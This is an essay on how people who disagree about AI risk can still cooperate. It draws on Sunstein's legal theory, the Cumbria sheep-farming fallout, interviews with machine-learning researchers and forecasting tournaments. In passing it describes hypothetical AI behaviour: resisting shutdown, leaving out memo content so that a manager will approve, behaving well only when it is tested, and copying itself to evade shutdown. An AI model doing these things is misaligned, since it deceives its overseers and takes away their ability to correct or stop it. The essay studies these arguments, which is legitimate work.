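Judges have to decide many cases quickly although they disagree about liberty, equality and much else. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argued that they manage this by agreeing on who wins and on a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper reasons. He called this an "incompletely theorised agreement". For example, three people can support the same law protecting endangered species, one out of a duty to nature, another because the species keep ecosystems stable, and the third because an obscure species might yield a medicine. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, advised people who are stuck on an abstraction to move to something more particular.

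The judge Stephen Breyer once explained that the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American courts relied on history because it couldn't work out a rational scale of punishments, as there were good arguments on opposing sides. He invited doubters to rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and then compare their list with their friends'.

People can also agree on a general principle and disagree about cases. Almost everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but they are divided over abortion. Sunstein counts this kind of agreement as incompletely theorised too, though it settles much less. American legislators have often been able to create a regulatory agency only by agreeing on a phrase, such as a requirement that its rules be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety". People who took no part in the agreement then have to decide what the phrase requires.

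The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe is a general principle of this sort, so people who share it may still disagree about what a bill should say. Sunstein's argument better supports the British policy professional in jenn's discussion, who advised both sides to focus on shared outcomes. Writers on AI policy have since applied the idea to AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers.

Sunstein thinks that judges show each other respect by leaving a colleague's deepest beliefs alone when they can decide a case without questioning them. But a judge can do that without learning anything from the colleague. Unlike most partnerships, courts also have the advantage of a definite case that they must decide, and of judges who will have to keep working together afterwards. People who are still working out what to propose have no such case, and their deeper beliefs may determine which proposals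 occur to them.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In May 1986 thunderstorms dropped radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* uses in-depth interviews with hill farmers to reconstruct what followed. At first scientists and political leaders said the effects would be negligible, but on 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists were confident the ban would last about three weeks, which farmers could accept because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. When the three weeks were up, the government extended the ban indefinitely. It soon reduced the restricted area in Cumbria from about 500 farms to 150, but those farms were still restricted when Wynne wrote his paper several years later.

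The forecast was wrong because it relied on observations of alkaline clay soils. Clay binds caesium chemically, so plants cannot take it up, and a lamb would eat contaminated grass only once. The soil on the hills is acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so plant roots absorbed it and the sheep ate it again. Scientists took about two years to find the mistake.

In the meantime, the government let farmers sell contaminated lambs if they marked them, but the price of marked sheep collapsed. Many lowland farmers bought them cheaply, grazed them on cleaner pasture until their contamination fell, and sold them at a large profit. Scientists still expected contamination on the hills to drop soon and advised hill farmers to hold on to their lambs. Those who waited disrupted their farms at some expense, then lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

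Some of the advice also showed that the experts did not know how hill farming works. They suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but it is so scarce that, as one farmer said, the lambs would have reduced it to "a desert in days", damaging the next year's breeding as well. An official mentioned straw as a possible feed, but a farmer told the interviewers he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at it.

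The clearest example was an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts of it on fenced plots and planned to test the sheep from each plot at intervals. Farmers pointed out that these sheep were used to roaming over open hills and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead but later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

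By then many farmers no longer believed the scientists on other questions. The Sellafield nuclear complex was close to the worst-affected area. A reactor there had caught fire in 1957, and the authorities had kept much about the fire secret. Scientists insisted that the new contamination came from Chernobyl, citing the ratio between two forms of caesium that decay at different speeds. The ratio was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and ten to one in typical material from Sellafield. When the interviewers asked farmers why they doubted this, many talked about the fire. They were explaining why they did not trust the people presenting the evidence, although the researchers at first thought this did not answer the question. Officials later admitted that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Many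 farmers had been wrong to play down Chernobyl's part, but the scientists had also been too sure of themselves.

Few farmers said any of this in public. Some had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and others felt unable to argue with experts. One said, "We can't argue with them, but you can think your own ideas." An official at a public meeting could easily have mistaken their silence for agreement.

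Wynne concluded that people judge experts not only by what they say but also by whether their predictions come true, whether they pay attention to other people's knowledge, whether they admit mistakes and whom they work for. He saw an underlying struggle over identity, in which the farmers were defending their standing as specialists. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, was sceptical of that interpretation. A simpler explanation is that people stop trusting forecasters whose forecasts fail. The interviews cannot rule this out, because in Cumbria the failed forecasts and the disregard for the farmers occurred together.

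Still, the two kinds of mistake had different remedies. Listening to farmers would probably not have corrected the model of the soil, since they had no special knowledge of how caesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known about the problem and warned the government, but that advisers who thought mainly in terms of physics ignored them. If so, the most damaging failure of respect was between two groups of scientists. The farmers did know about fences, grazing and straw, and taking their advice would have prevented the mistakes on those subjects, whether or not it increased trust.

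### Knowledge, teamwork and trust in numbers

Wynne was arguing against an idea he found in a 1985 report by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. The report expressed concern that the public could not or would not understand correct messages from experts. Critics call this the "deficit model", the assumption that outsiders disagree with experts because they lack information.

Allum and colleagues tested the idea in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts had more favourable attitudes to science, but the correlation was only about 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The relationship varied more between areas of science than between countries. The weak correlation suggests that general science education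 would do little to win people over. It is weaker evidence about outreach to officials who have never heard that AI might cause human extinction, because learning of a particular danger for the first time is different from scoring well on a science quiz.

Shared understanding is more strongly connected with how well teams perform. In *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2010), DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies of "team cognition", which includes a common picture of the task and knowledge of who knows what. Its correlation with performance was about 0.38. In *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of about 0.35 across 107 studies, ranging from 0.22 to 0.42 for different kinds of team. Part of the correlation may arise because teams that do well have more chance to develop a common picture. The studies also concern understanding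 of the job, so a lawyer and a researcher could score highly while disagreeing completely about the long-term future.

*They just don't understand us* (Livingstone and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies of relations between groups. People who felt that another group understood their own group's point of view tended to trust the other group more. But people can feel understood when they aren't. A good listener could create that feeling and then change nothing, which might make people angrier when they found out.

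### Work that can be handed over and work that needs correcting

Collectors at the Berkeley museum could hand over a labelled skin for somebody to check on arrival. Radar developers in the Second World War could not divide their work so neatly. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which opened in late 1940, put physicists and electrical engineers at adjacent desks, grouped by the part of the radar they were building. One physicist wrote that working in the same group was faster and less painful than relying on seminars or written reports. Seminars seldom went into enough detail, he explained, and reports were either too detailed or "simply unread".

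The theorist Julian Schwinger learned a new way of working from engineers at the laboratory. The usual methods for analysing radio circuits failed for microwaves. Galison describes how Schwinger began with the fundamental equations of electromagnetism and gradually adopted the engineers' habit of replacing a complicated component with a simple imaginary circuit. The circuit gave the same output for the same input, and they ignored everything else inside the component. After the war Schwinger took the same approach to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, and he later won a Nobel Prize. He respected the engineers enough to let their methods change how he did his own work. The war brought the two professions together, but he learned the method through years of solving problems with engineers.

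In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison uses this story to answer the objection that "trade" assumes a bargain between equals. The physicists had more prestige than the engineers and controlled the programme, yet the engineers still influenced the physicists' most abstract theory. This is a fair but partial answer, because the physicists could not build radar without the engineers, and they knew it. In Cumbria, the government could ban the sale of sheep without help from farmers, so officials could ignore the farmers with little immediate harm to themselves. Professionals who depend on AI safety funders may be more like the farmers, unless the funders recognise that they need the professionals.

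People can sometimes correct each other without much mutual understanding. Around 1990, two Norwegian mathematicians used a computer to count the curves of a certain kind on a geometrical shape and got 2,682,549,425. Physicists working on string theory got 317,206,375, using a method the mathematicians found incomprehensible. The Norwegians then discovered an error in their program, and their corrected answer matched the physicists'. According to Galison, the two groups began learning each other's methods only after this, with joint papers, conferences and eventually graduate programmes.

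They were lucky to have a number to compare. No calculation can show whether a lawyer is right that a clause will never pass, so researchers have to judge the lawyer's reasons, or at least know when to defer. The studies of teams and the failures in Cumbria are better guides to work where one side can see mistakes that the other can't. The museum, the physics textbook and the agreements between judges are better guides to tasks with a clear result, such as checking a contract or endorsing a particular rule. Even then, somebody who knows what both sides need usually has to design the task.

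The scientists in Cumbria mistakenly treated their work as handing over advice. They expected to supply the forecast and the farmers to follow it.

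## Conversations with machine-learning researchers and other academics

Machine-learning researchers build AI systems that learn from data, the kind the AI safety community expects to become dangerous. Unlike most outsiders, they often know the technology better than the people who warn about it. Since 2022, a few people have presented the case for existential risk to them, usually in individual conversations, and some have followed up later to see what effect this had. Most researchers were willing to listen, and a fair number changed their minds about something, but far fewer did anything new.

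### What 97 researchers thought of the arguments

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates found 92 of them through the previous year's submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and five through informal recommendations. Most were early in their careers. Their median age was about 30, and the group included 38 doctoral students and only three full professors. Three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

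Gates put two arguments to them, using the example of an AI that runs a company. The alignment argument holds that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The owner may ask the AI to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, running out of money or causing side effects, but these wishes are hard to turn into a formula that a machine can optimise. The shutdown argument, a case of instrumental convergence, holds that such a system will have an incentive to stop people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off. If the AI needs a manager to approve a one-page memo, for example, it might leave out whatever would make the manager say no.

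Of the 97 researchers, 55 accepted the alignment argument and 55 accepted the shutdown argument. These counts overstate agreement because they include anyone who called an argument valid at any point in the conversation. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point. Some expected engineers to solve the problem during normal development or catch it in testing. Others said that perfect alignment is unnecessary, or that people have alignment problems too, so an AI's failures might not be much worse. The most common replies to the shutdown argument were that nobody would design a system with such incentives and that people or other AI systems would monitor it. Seventeen people thought misuse of AI was the bigger problem.

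Several of these objections are about how engineers build and test software, which the researchers knew from experience. The objections may still be wrong, since a system that can recognise a test could behave well only during it. But anyone who hopes to persuade such a researcher has to know what testing involves and why the researcher trusts it.

### From changed beliefs to new work

At the end of July 2022, Gates's team emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 (95%) replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action at work. Interviewees could answer the question about actions only with yes or no, so a new action could mean anything from reading a paper to changing research topic.

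People who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than everyone else (about 60%), so reporting a lasting effect did not necessarily mean agreeing. Some of the unconvinced may have come away with a better idea of what they disagreed with.

Gates also recorded answers from 55 people on whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need more knowledge, a more specific research question, or some incentive. People who declined said that they had other priorities, that the problem was not theirs to solve, that they wanted to see examples in current systems, or that they were too far from the forefront of the research to be useful.

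Accepting the alignment argument made almost no difference to whether people were interested in alignment work. Among the 50 people with a recorded view on both, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested or already doing such work, compared with 31% of those who rejected it. None of the 13 interested people later reported a new action. The 12 people who did report one had all either said no to alignment work or given no answer. These numbers are small. If the interested people had acted as often as those who said no, only about three of them would have done anything, so their inaction could be chance. Still, the 13 had said what they lacked, and another conversation about whether AI is dangerous would not have given them a research problem or a reason to think their careers could survive a move into alignment.

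The study has serious limits. Gates had no control group, so nobody can tell how many researchers would have changed their views over those months anyway. The results are also self-reported. Gates tended not to ask about alignment work when someone had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them, so 13 out of 55 probably overstates the interest. The sceptics Gates did ask may also have been unusually open-minded, which could explain why they seemed as interested as everyone else.

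The interviews also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a researcher today would start the same conversation with very different expectations. At the time, 22% of the researchers interviewed said humanity would never build AI of roughly human ability. Of those who expected it, only about a third thought it might arrive within 50 years.

Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, thought that the relationship between interviewer and researcher mattered a great deal, separately from how persuasive the arguments were, and compared the interviews to therapy. Gates worried that young effective altruists sometimes imagine researchers as impressionable people much like themselves. Someone with an established career has a more developed view of the world, and fitting a new idea into it takes a real dialogue. Gates suspected that an interviewer also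 has to belong to the researcher's world in some way, as a colleague or graduate student does. This supports the view that cooperation requires mutual understanding, but the interviews could not test it because Gates, who was friendly, well informed and from a prestigious university, conducted all of them.

The non-profit Arkose, whose website hosts the interviews, later offered something close to what the 13 interested researchers had asked for. Between December 2023 and June 2025 its staff held calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals. Staff introduced the catastrophic risks, connected safety research to each person's expertise, and went through specific jobs, grants and ways to learn more. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and only 4% of participants had more than one. Staff could also introduce people to one of 41 advisers, and 114 participants set themselves goals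 for a later check-in.

Just over half of the participants gave feedback right after the call, and 78% of those said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 40% of all participants, and the call's effect on those who gave no feedback is unknown. The participants were also an unusual group, since only 2.3% of the people Arkose contacted responded. Arkose sent another form six months later and reported that people had taken "a variety of concrete actions". It kept most details private, so its results are hard to compare with the 15% in Gates's follow-up.

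Arkose appealed for $200,000 to keep going for another year, and wrote that several funders had said it was close to their bar for funding. It did not get the money and closed. The funders gave little or no explanation. When a reader asked, Arkose guessed that they might fear clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety.

A researcher who works near machine learning described one of these conversations in a blog post called *AI Safety*. Two AI safety researchers, Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, had publicly invited sceptics to talk with them. The blogger liked the format because the two seemed most interested in finding out which premises of the argument an outsider found plausible. The blogger agreed with most of their description of the present but doubted that anyone can forecast so far ahead, or that AI systems would avoid the coordination problems that slow down groups of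 people. The conversation ended without agreement, but the blogger asked for reading recommendations and then worked through an introduction to the subject, noting which claims seemed unproven. The blogger could now criticise the argument usefully, which many people who accept it after a short briefing could not do.

### Alarm, incentives and relabelled research

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on 100 to 200 conversations that Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, had mostly with other doctoral students in Germany and at European machine-learning events. Some of the conversations began at a poster titled "AI safety introduction—questions welcome".

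Most people were more open than Hobbhahn had expected, but they disliked alarmism. When Hobbhahn began with existential risk, listeners tended to suspect a bid for attention or a "Pascal's mugging", an argument that people should concede something because of a small chance of an enormous disaster. Hobbhahn sympathised, having felt the same doubt when people predict, without explaining how, that fertiliser or nuclear power plants will end civilisation. Conversations went better when Hobbhahn began with a technical problem, such as nobody being able to see why a large model produces the output it does. Hobbhahn then asked what might go wrong with a much more powerful system of the same kind. Hobbhahn also stopped trying to convert people and instead explained why some researchers worry.

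One commenter objected that if people avoid existential risk when they present AI safety, listeners will keep misunderstanding the field. Many academics already took "AI safety" to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. Hobbhahn replied that existential risk often came up, but only after about half an hour. Someone presenting a poster or a short briefing may not have that long and must choose what to put first. People who see only that part may agree to something much milder than the presenter has in mind.

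Written material has the same problem of tone. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a post from December 2022, ranks introductory readings by how machine-learning researchers responded to them. A series by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard came near the bottom, although Hobbhahn had found that Cotra's detailed arguments were usually well received in conversation. Perhaps these arguments work better when someone is there to answer questions.

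Even academics who agreed that AI safety was a very big problem, and knew that they could contribute, rarely changed their work. Their careers depend on publications and citations, and they knew that much of academia did not take AI safety seriously. Hobbhahn concluded that it was unreasonable to tell them to drop their current work, and more helpful to suggest a related topic. For instance, someone who trains systems by trial and error could study how to design the rewards that guide the training.

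Some took an easier route and described their existing research as safety work, as Hobbhahn admitted doing. A former physics student on LessWrong tried something similar after ChatGPT appeared, choosing projects that would interest an adviser and also bear on alignment. The student later judged that none of this work had direct value. People who relabel their work this way may be sincerely worried about the risk, but the practice resembles the insincere grant applications that jenn feared, with a journal or supervisor setting the terms instead of a funder.

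In a later review of the post, Hobbhahn reported talking more to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and finding people much more receptive. More of them than Hobbhahn expected had spread the message or changed what they did, though "probably still less than 1 in 10". The figure is an impression rather than a count, but Hobbhahn had hoped it would be higher.

### Whose expertise counts

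Most of this outreach was meant to bring knowledge from the AI safety community to academics, but Hobbhahn found that some knowledge needed to go the other way. Academics had already published a great deal on how to make models robust and interpret them, and AI safety researchers were sometimes reinventing it. Those who used the methods every day could also say which ones failed in practice. A commenter who was fairly new to LessWrong had met professors puzzled by how little the AI safety literature connected with theirs. The commenter had also noticed that the AI safety literature sometimes gave new meanings to terms academics already used. A professor who searches for such a term may find only blog posts and may conclude that the writers never looked at the existing research.

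Researchers outside computer science face a higher barrier to collaboration. Geoffrey, a commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members over six years, mainly behavioural and biological scientists. Many of them study human values, so they were excited to hear that AI should be aligned with those values. They asked whether AI safety insiders would respect their expertise and want to collaborate. Geoffrey had to answer "Probably not, given the current culture of AI safety research", because the field treated technical knowledge of machine learning as a requirement for taking part.

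These scientists already accepted that the problem was worth working on, and they were offering help. They went no further because they expected nobody to act on what they knew, and an insider confirmed that expectation. The obstacle was a lack of mutual respect, which further argument about existential risk could not have fixed. However, the comment reports one person's judgement in 2022, not the experience of a scientist who tried and failed. In reply, the operations director of PIBBSS, a fellowship programme for researchers from other disciplines, asked Geoffrey to send such people there.

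In *Preliminary investigations on if STEM and EA communities could benefit*, a staff member at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology, reports on roughly 20 conversations with people who research or coordinate work on existential risks. All of them saw a gap between effective altruists and working scientists, and all but one thought more overlap would help. Three warned that scientists might see a focus on risk as an attempt to hold back progress. They also said that meetings between the two groups would need open communication and mutual respect to avoid making the divide worse.

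The institute also sent a survey to about 1,800 people in its own network of scientists and technologists, and 41 replied. Of these, 80% thought that both communities could benefit from more interaction. But 45% of the respondents already considered themselves involved in effective altruism, so the survey mostly missed people far from the AI safety community. The staff member acknowledged that the wording of the questions in the conversations might have encouraged agreement. One dissenter wanted the institute to spend its effort debunking popular claims about existential risk, especially those used to justify restrictions on technology. A commenter who co-directed a group for engineers suggested getting engineers to work on the risks without trying to merge the communities.

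### Whether knowing more makes people worry more

Most of the 111 AI experts in Field's survey, published in 2025, thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet a third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it, and 58% knew as little about "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people. The experts who knew these ideas least also tended to worry least. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off" AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

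People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it, so concern may lead to familiarity instead of the other way round. The survey therefore does not show that AI safety advocates could win people over by teaching them, which is roughly what the deficit model assumes.

The link between knowing AI safety terms and being concerned about the risks could also come from a difference between professions. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship in Cambridge that funded the survey. They knew the terms because of their work. They also firmly rejected the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, while academics averaged 3.27. If a survey mixes ten such people with a hundred others, familiarity will tend to go with concern even if knowing the terms makes no difference to the hundred.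 The link was weak in any case. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

Field also ran an experiment to test whether reading warnings about AI changes minds. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings, including a sober one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario raised it no more than the news article did. One reader complained that the text "extrapolate[d] naively from a graph". Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, and the reading took a few minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed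 a modest effect.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 produced a clearer shift. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a paper by the two speakers, compares answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The average probability they gave for extinction or a similar loss of human power, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

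Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Before the talk, people who knew more about the arguments gave much the same estimates as people who knew less. Afterwards, people who knew less gave higher estimates than people who knew more, the reverse of the pattern in Field's survey.

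This audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and there was no comparison group. People answered minutes after hearing Soares, so some may have felt pressure to agree, and nobody asked whether they intended to do anything. Still, the results suggest that hearing the argument for the first time can change newcomers' views, and that further exposure has less effect. That helps the case for short briefings. But after about an hour, the newcomers had also gained the most confidence in their estimates, which might make them harder to correct later.

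More recent evidence about researchers is scarce. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisation ran its large survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but the 2024 results were still unpublished in late 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) put the same question to 241 AI models and still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

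The survey has also annoyed some participants. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about human extinction without specifying a mechanism. He thought such talk distracts from more urgent harms. Hobbhahn met the same reaction when starting with existential risk, and a questionnaire leaves no room for a half-hour discussion to address it.

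### Mathematicians who ask what to do

By 2026 some academics had seen AI do advanced work in their own field and no longer needed a thought experiment about an AI that runs a company. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong post by an academic mathematician, describes colleagues in distress because amateurs were getting AI models to prove theorems that could have made a career. They mostly feared for their jobs. A year earlier, colleagues had responded with incredulous stares when the writer explained the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. This time they asked, "So what should I do now?" and the writer had no good answer.

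After conversations with the writer, about 20 people the writer knew personally came to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 5%. That is a modest threshold, since 5% was the median answer among AI researchers in 2023. The writer sometimes had to press people to keep them from drifting to more comfortable topics, and thought the conversations might work only because of existing trust. Repeating them with ten times as many people, most of them acquaintances, looked demanding, risky and less likely to succeed.

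The writer mainly hoped to stop mathematicians from joining the leading AI companies before they had heard the argument about existential risk, and saw recruiting them to alignment research as a stretch goal. According to the post, some had already left for OpenAI without considering the risk for five minutes. Others moved because of the risk. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, for which a reporter talked to 20 mathematicians, opens with Jacob Tsimerman, who announced in July 2026 that he was leaving to work on AI safety. The LessWrong post adds that he had just won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and was going to OpenAI. Two mathematicians could therefore accept the same risk and disagree about whether a job at an AI company reduces or increases it.

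One commenter recalled an old strategy of turning alignment questions into mathematical puzzles to attract mathematicians, and asked whether it had ever worked. Nobody gave an example of it working. Another commenter thought that many of the open problems were either too vague or too hard to make progress on, and a working mathematician agreed. A mathematician named Lionel had just launched a public collection of open problems in eight research areas, based on more than 100 pages that AI models generated while he was writing a survey paper. If these problems turn out to matter for safety, they are the kind of specific research questions that Gates's interviewees had wanted four years earlier.

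A commenter on jenn's post about the shared office was trying to persuade academic mathematicians that the risk was real, and had succeeded with about ten in person. Almost all of them then leaned towards what jenn called the "professional" side. They did not want to join the community that had first warned them of the risk, and the commenter did not mention what any of them did next. The commenter had also heard that the project should avoid the LessWrong name, but did not know whether this was one person's prejudice, sound advice about academics or a warning that applied to the public as well.

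## Forecasters who worked through their disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, gave people who disagreed about AI two months to talk and work out why, far longer than Gates's interviews with AI researchers lasted. By the end, each side could explain the other's reasoning, but they disagreed about the size of the risk almost as much as before. Separately, two teams of writers with opposed forecasts found they could still recommend many of the same policies.

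### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The institute began with a larger event, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to a summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study existential risk in general.

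Participants worked in teams and competed for money. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, which makes sense because many of the questions can't be answered until 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on good predictions.

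AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the risk from AI after discussing it. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

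Critics doubted that the participants had understood each other. Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that some of the "AI experts" might be people who make robot arms. He thought a couple of months was too little time to discuss AI alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and that he was not ready to explain why he disagreed.

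### Two months with the other side

The institute answered these critics with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out exactly where and why they disagree. It ran in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The institute recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. It looked for people who had explained their forecasts well and seemed easy to work with. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10%. It began looking for them by asking for recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

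The sceptics started with readings on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. Both had to summarise the other's view before looking for the source of their disagreement. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls and stepped into a few online exchanges that had turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week.

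At the end everyone listed the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' main points were that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everybody is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case in much the same terms. The sceptics described the concerned participants' case about as well, naming the difficulty of alignment, the speed of recent progress and the pressure on companies to be careless. One sceptic, whom the institute calls Blake, even wrote in the voice of the other team and complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

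This comes close to mutual understanding. But the researchers judged the match themselves by comparing the lists, and did not ask participants during the project whether the other group had understood them. A few participants complained of being misunderstood. Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, and one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied.

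The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even this small shift had little to do with the conversations. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

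Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but these sceptics had the information and hardly changed their views. However, the institute chose people who had already gone through one persuasion tournament without being persuaded, so an academic hearing the argument for the first time may well be easier to convince.

### How to score a crux

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind about the main forecast. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 ideas. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and longer forecasts on four questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

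Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to about 15.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to the 20% she started with (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20).

A question scores well for Alice if she expects the answer to change her estimate a lot. The size of a change is measured with logarithms, so that small changes near zero still count. When an estimate moves from *p* to *q*, the size of the change is *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). With logarithms to base 10, this is 0.0080 for a "yes" and 0.0027 for a "no". Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives the question a score of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score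 0.217, so the question is worth about 2% of that. This is about as good as the best questions that the median concerned participant had for 2030.

A second score measures how much closer the answer to a question should bring two people's estimates. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. They considered whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

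If testers found this, Blake's forecast would rise only to 0.22% but Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30.3 points. If they did not, Blake's would stay at about 0.2% and Yael's would drop to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combined into 22%. Weighted by that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. On their logarithmic scale, they put the reduction slightly higher, at 5.35% of the disagreement, or 1.2 points.

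### What would change their minds

That was the strongest crux they found. The table gives each group's median forecast for eight of the questions, all about events by 2030, and how much the answer to each should change the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% smaller |
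| An AI-controlled robot assembles a complicated model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% smaller |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% smaller |
| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software without being asked | 10% | 2% | 1.6% smaller |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0.1% smaller |
| The US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | almost unchanged |
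| An enforced international pause lasts at least six months | 5% | 3% | 1.5% larger |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 10.3% larger |

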